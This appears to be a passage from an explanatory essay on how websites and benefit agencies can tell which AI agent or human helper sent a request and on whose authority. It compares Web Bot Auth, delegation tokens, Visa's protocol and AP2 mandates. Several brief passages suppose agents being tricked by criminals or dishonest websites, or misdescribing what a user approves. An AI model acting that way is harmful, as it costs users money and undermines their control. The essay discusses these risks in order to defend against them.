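Separate log-ins give the most evidence of a helper's authority. The Dutch government lets people authorise a relative for a particular service, such as the income-tax return, and the relative signs in with their own DigiD log-in. Some banks let a helper view an account but not make payments from it.

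| Arrangement | Who is acting? | For whom? | Within what limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney | Known once the bank has accepted it | Known | Those in the document, which may be very wide |
| Representative payee or appointee | Known | Known | That person's benefits |
| Tax preparer's number | Known | Known | Not shown, because the client's approval stays with the preparer |
| Separate carer log-in | Known | Known | Those the bank or agency enforces |
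| Shared password | Looks like the account holder | Known | None |

It is hard to tell how many helpers have formal authority, because those without it leave no record of helping. The Social Security Administration has several million representative payees, while AARP counted 63 million family caregivers. The comparison is rough, since many caregivers never handle money and many payees are parents who receive a child's benefit. In Chile, the rules forbid sharing the digital key, so much of the help from relatives presumably breaks them.

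Helpers have good reasons not to register. A power of attorney can take weeks and cost money, while a library volunteer spends seven minutes on a claim. A mother may want her son to file one form without giving him control of her affairs. Sharing the password works immediately and causes no trouble until a bank notices the unfamiliar phone.

Identifying a helper can also put their clients at risk. The Dutch tax authority put taxpayers on a fraud register because they had used a suspected adviser, whose number it could see. A helper who knew this might prefer to stay anonymous. Registration protects people only if the agency uses it to understand a cluster as well as to find everyone in it.

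A simpler arrangement would suit the library. An unemployment form could have a field for a site number, like the one American volunteer tax clinics use. The agency could then see why the claims came from a shared laptop, and the volunteer would have no power over them. A criminal could copy the library's number, but the agency could phone the library to ask whether it held a session that Tuesday.

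### Which agent sent this request?

A website operator dealing with an AI agent may want to know which agent it is and on whose authority it is acting. Knowing one does not establish the other. For example, a bank may recognise an accountant's office but not know whether the client approved a payment.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a method for identifying the agent. The agent's operator creates two matching keys, a private one that produces signatures and a public one that can only check them. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.

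The agent then adds to each request a signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the address of the public key. The signature must cover the name of the website and its own creation and expiry times. The draft recommends that the signature expire within 24 hours.

The website fetches the public key, keeps a copy and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, someone who holds the operator's private key signed the request. The website can then use the key's address as the agent's name, even if the agent's internet address changes.

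The signature may cover only a small part of the request. If it covers only the website's name, anyone who copies it can attach it to another request to the same site until it expires. The signature also doesn't cover a form's contents unless the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from those contents. A benefit office would have to require the digest to know that the agent sent the answers on the form.

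Even a complete signature doesn't identify the user, because the protocol does not authenticate people or define how they delegate authority to an agent. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show whether the agent is benign or the request authorised. They also expect websites to limit traffic by the key's address. Everyone who uses one company's agent would have the same address, so it would become another shared identifier.

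### On whose authority?

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that comes from the user. The credential builds on OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with" buttons, and uses three digital tokens.

The user first proves who she is to an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies her. She or her software then registers the agent, which gets its own token with an identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities. Finally, she signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and lists what the agent may do. It also includes an expiry time or a way for a service to check whether she has withdrawn permission. A website that trusts the identity provider can check all three tokens.

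For example, a user booking a holiday could give an agent her card number and tell it to stay within budget, but she would be relying on the agent to obey and to resist anyone who tried to trick it. With a delegation token, the booking service would store the card and refuse any payment above her limit, so the agent's mistakes could cost her no more than the limit.

The credential must state the limits in a form that ordinary software can enforce, because words such as "sensitive data" mean different things in different places. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into exact rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. They prefer rules about resources, such as which accounts the agent may open, to rules about tasks. With resource rules, criminals who deceive the agent still can't use it to empty an account it isn't allowed to open.

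Agents may also pass work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes cryptographic methods that stop a second agent from getting wider permissions than the first. It also describes VERA, a design in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. One client could withdraw her permission without stopping the agent's work for the others, whereas under guilt by association, suspicion of one client can spread to the rest.

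### How the payment companies do it

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare in October 2025. Visa vets an agent and gives it a signature key. A shop that receives a request from the agent checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. The signatures use the same standard as Web Bot Auth.

According to Visa (2025), the signed message contains the agent's intention to look at or buy a product, whether the customer already has an account with the shop, and optional payment details. It mainly identifies the agent. Another product, Visa Payment Passkeys, establishes the customer's authority by confirming her identity and linking each payment to her instruction.

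Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) starts with the customer's permission, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a mandate. A mandate is a signed record of what the agent may buy and pay. One mandate goes to the shop and the other to the companies that handle the payment.

Suppose a woman wants two concert tickets for at most $150 in total, and they go on sale while she is at work. Her agent drafts open mandates with these limits, which she sees and approves on a separate screen. AP2 requires this screen to run on ordinary software without a language model, so an AI system can't misdescribe what she is signing. Her approval also names the agent's public key, so another agent can't use the approval.

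On Friday the agent finds two tickets for $140, and the shop sends it a signed offer. The agent signs closed mandates for exactly that purchase and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks that the tickets fit her limits, and the company holding her card details checks the payment before releasing anything. Both checks run on ordinary software. The agent may not use the same open mandate for a second purchase unless the first attempt was rejected. Signed receipts record the result.

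If she is present, she approves the exact purchase and the agent needs no open mandates.

| Scheme | Which agent? | On whose authority? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | No | Working-group draft, September 2026 |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, if Visa has approved it | Only together with Payment Passkeys | Live purchases in Europe, July 2026 |
| AP2 | Partly, through the agent's key | Yes, for purchases | Version 0.2, which an industry group is developing |
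| South and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for any service | Research proposal, January 2025 |

Web Bot Auth is the closest to becoming a common internet standard. In August 2026 it was still Meunier and Major's own draft. In September, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, published its version. That draft expires in March 2027 unless the group renews or replaces it. Some agents already use an older format.

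Visa has made the most progress with real purchases. Visa (2026) announced that agents were buying from European merchants, including the travel company lastminute.com, and that more than 30 card issuers were taking part. It did not say how many purchases the agents had made or how many were disputed.

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, to make it independent of any one platform. Version 0.2 added payments while the user is absent, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is developing AP2 together with Verifiable Intent, a related contribution from Mastercard. AP2 is also an optional extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping by agent. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that the extension works only if both the shop and the agent's platform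 support it.

The card industry hasn't settled on one method. In September, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the three companies were trying to make their systems work together. In October, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a draft framework from EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards. The proposed service would let payment companies look up, before, during and after a purchase, what the customer had authorised.

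PYMNTS found that 56% of customers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

All of these payment systems are designed for purchases from a shop. A benefit claim involves no purchase, so of these four schemes only South and colleagues' proposal would let an agent show a benefit office that a claimant had authorised it to file.

### A fraudster can register too

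Anyone can publish a key, and a criminal can sign up with a respectable provider and use its agent, whose signature will be valid. A criminal who has stolen someone's identity may also be able to sign a delegation token in that person's name. South and colleagues would allow a service to link the token to something as simple as an email account, which a thief can create in minutes. A stronger identity check would stop more thieves but would also exclude people without photo identification, as such checks did in American unemployment offices.

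A signature gives an agent a lasting name, under which a website can keep a record. Meunier and Major concede that an operator can abandon its name and start again, and say the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. Cloudflare says that identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour and that it continuously checks whether verified bots respect websites' preferences. However, a bot that respects those preferences can still use a stolen card.

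Even so, signatures could help a shop a lot. Take the shop that received 30,000 honest purchases by agents and 10,000 by scripts testing stolen cards. Suppose 80% of the honest agents sign their requests and only 5% of the scripts do. If the shop blocks only unsigned purchases, it stops 9,500 fraudulent ones and 6,000 honest ones, and precision rises from 25% to 61%.

If criminals then learn to sign half of their purchases, the rule stops 5,000 fraudulent purchases and the same 6,000 honest ones, and precision falls to 45%. The 6,000 honest customers are blocked only because their agents don't sign. Meunier and Major warn against this use of the protocol, arguing that a website can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, not even whether it is a machine. That is true at first, but if nearly every honest agent signed, a missing signature would become evidence, and websites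 would surely use it.

### Did the user want this purchase?

A signature from the agent shows only that the agent sent the request. A mandate records what the user approved, but the agent may still buy something she would have refused. It could buy seats behind a pillar for $149 without breaking the limits on the concert tickets. A dishonest website could trick it into choosing the worse of two offers. Or a fraudster could have persuaded the woman herself to sign, and then every check would succeed.

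Human helpers raise the same difficulty. When a dishonest form-filler invents children on a client's benefit form, the client's signature is real, but she doesn't know what she is approving.

Tighter limits reduce the possible harm, and a system can ask the user again before an unusual step. But people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". They recommend fixed rules for common cases and questions only for rare or sensitive ones. A benefit claim would justify a question each time, because a person files it once and it may affect her income for months.

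Mandates could also help after something has gone wrong. The signed offer, mandates and receipts show what the shop offered, what the user allowed and what the agent accepted. If the woman had allowed $150 and the agent paid $400, she would have good evidence against the shop that took the money. However, AP2's specification doesn't cover how disputes are handled. Visa also gave no details when it launched its protocol on how it would settle disputes over purchases that customers hadn't authorised, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

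Another weak point of AP2 is that a shop may accept a mandate because the agent's provider is on a list of trusted providers, rather than because the mandate was signed with the user's own credential. The shop is then taking a company's word for what the user wanted. One company may also run the agent, the approval screen and the service that holds the card, which makes it harder for each to serve as a check on the others.

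### Who decides which agents to trust?

A list of trusted agents gives power to whoever keeps it. VentureBeat reported that Visa would not say how many agents it had approved or how long approval took, and did not give its exact criteria or say whether it charged a fee. A start-up could wait months while a large competitor's agent was already shopping. The companies writing the common rules also have a stake in them. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group that is developing the payment standards, and Amazon, which blocks other companies' agents, has a vice-chair in the authentication group.

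With Web Bot Auth, an operator can publish a key without anyone's approval, and a website can check it without an earlier agreement. Cloudflare has also proposed an open format for registries of such keys, so that no single company has to keep the list. But a website can still admit only the few agents it already knows.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law should limit this discretion, so that a person entitled to use a service can normally use it through an agent she has authorised. It compares the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, using the patient's authority without gaining any new authority. Websites could still restrict agents for reasons such as fraud, privacy or server costs, but only with evidence of a concrete risk and by the mildest means that would work. Protecting a company's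 own agent from competition would probably not count as a valid reason. One of the paper's writers works for an AI company and so has an interest in the question.

The paper is less generous to human helpers than to AI agents. It accepts that a website may forbid customers from lending their accounts, because the borrower may get for free what they would otherwise pay for. This is a fair point about a newspaper subscription, but a daughter who pays her father's electricity bill or a volunteer who files a neighbour's claim isn't getting anything for free that they would otherwise buy. The case for letting an AI agent act applies at least as strongly to these helpers.

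Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act in June 2026, which Pattison and colleagues consider close to their own proposals. Until a law like this passes, an agent's access depends mostly on websites' policies and the courts.

### What identification reveals

If someone runs an open-source agent on her own laptop and signs its requests with her own key, every website she visits can recognise the key, and the sites could share information about her. Meunier and Major therefore advise against keys that belong to one individual. If she doesn't sign, her agent looks like the many scripts that don't sign either. A customer of a large provider avoids both problems because the provider uses the same key for all its customers.

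Delegation credentials can expose private information. A record that a man has authorised his daughter to manage his money may reveal that he is ill. South and colleagues suggest credentials that let people disclose only the facts a service needs, and AP2 requires agents to show only the limits that apply to the purchase. The ticket seller would see the $150 limit but not the same woman's budget for medicines.

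For services that people can use anonymously, Pattison and colleagues propose that an agent prove it is authorised without revealing by whom. Cloudflare supports anonymous credentials for a similar purpose. The drawback is that a website can't take a user's past good behaviour into account if it can't recognise her when she returns. This matters less to a benefit office, which has to know the claimant's name anyway. Its main duty would be to keep the helper's name from becoming grounds for suspicion.

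### Safeguards that need no credential

Most helpers won't have a credential for years, and some will never get one. An agency can protect them and their clients by changing what it does after its system flags possible fraud.

An agency can ask about a flagged claim before it stops payment. Suppose it flags 1,000 people who each receive $300 a week, and 17% are fraudsters, as under the shared-device rule. If it keeps paying while it allows three weeks for an answer, about $153,000 goes to the 170 fraudsters. If it stops payment first, it withholds about $747,000 from the 830 honest people. The agency may never recover what it pays the fraudsters, while the honest people should eventually get their money, but a family that has missed its rent can't wait for it.

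The rule that also required a shared bank account had a precision of 91%, which makes the sums $819,000 and $81,000. Holding the payment is then easier to defend, as long as the agency asks at once. Asking first would have spared many of the 600,000 Californians with legitimate claims weeks without income. To reach people, the agency must also ask by phone or post as well as email, and it shouldn't treat silence as guilt.

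The agency can judge clients one by one. This would have prevented the Dutch tax authority from stopping the allowances of about 302 parents because it suspected their childminding agency. Judging people separately takes more staff, but a few calls can show which clusters are worth the effort. If the agency phones three of the thirty library clients at random, there is a 10% chance that it reaches the one fraudster, and at least two of the three will confirm their claims, whereas nobody will if all thirty claims use stolen names. Unanswered calls make the result less clear, so the agency may need to phone a few more people.

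An agency can count the outcomes of its fraud flags, including decisions that judges later reverse, and list unresolved cases separately. If Michigan's agency had done this, it could have stopped its automated fraud findings in spring 2014, when judges were already rejecting them.

Finally, it can record which of a helper's past claims were checked and found honest. If staff have checked 30 claims from a library and found 29 honest, that record should count when the next 30 arrive from the library's laptop. A fraud ring could build up a good record and then exploit it, so the record should lower a fraud score without exempting anyone from checks, and old entries should count for less. If the Dutch fraud register had recorded cleared cases, it would not have treated a taxpayer's second entry as a warning when an inspector had found nothing wrong the first time.
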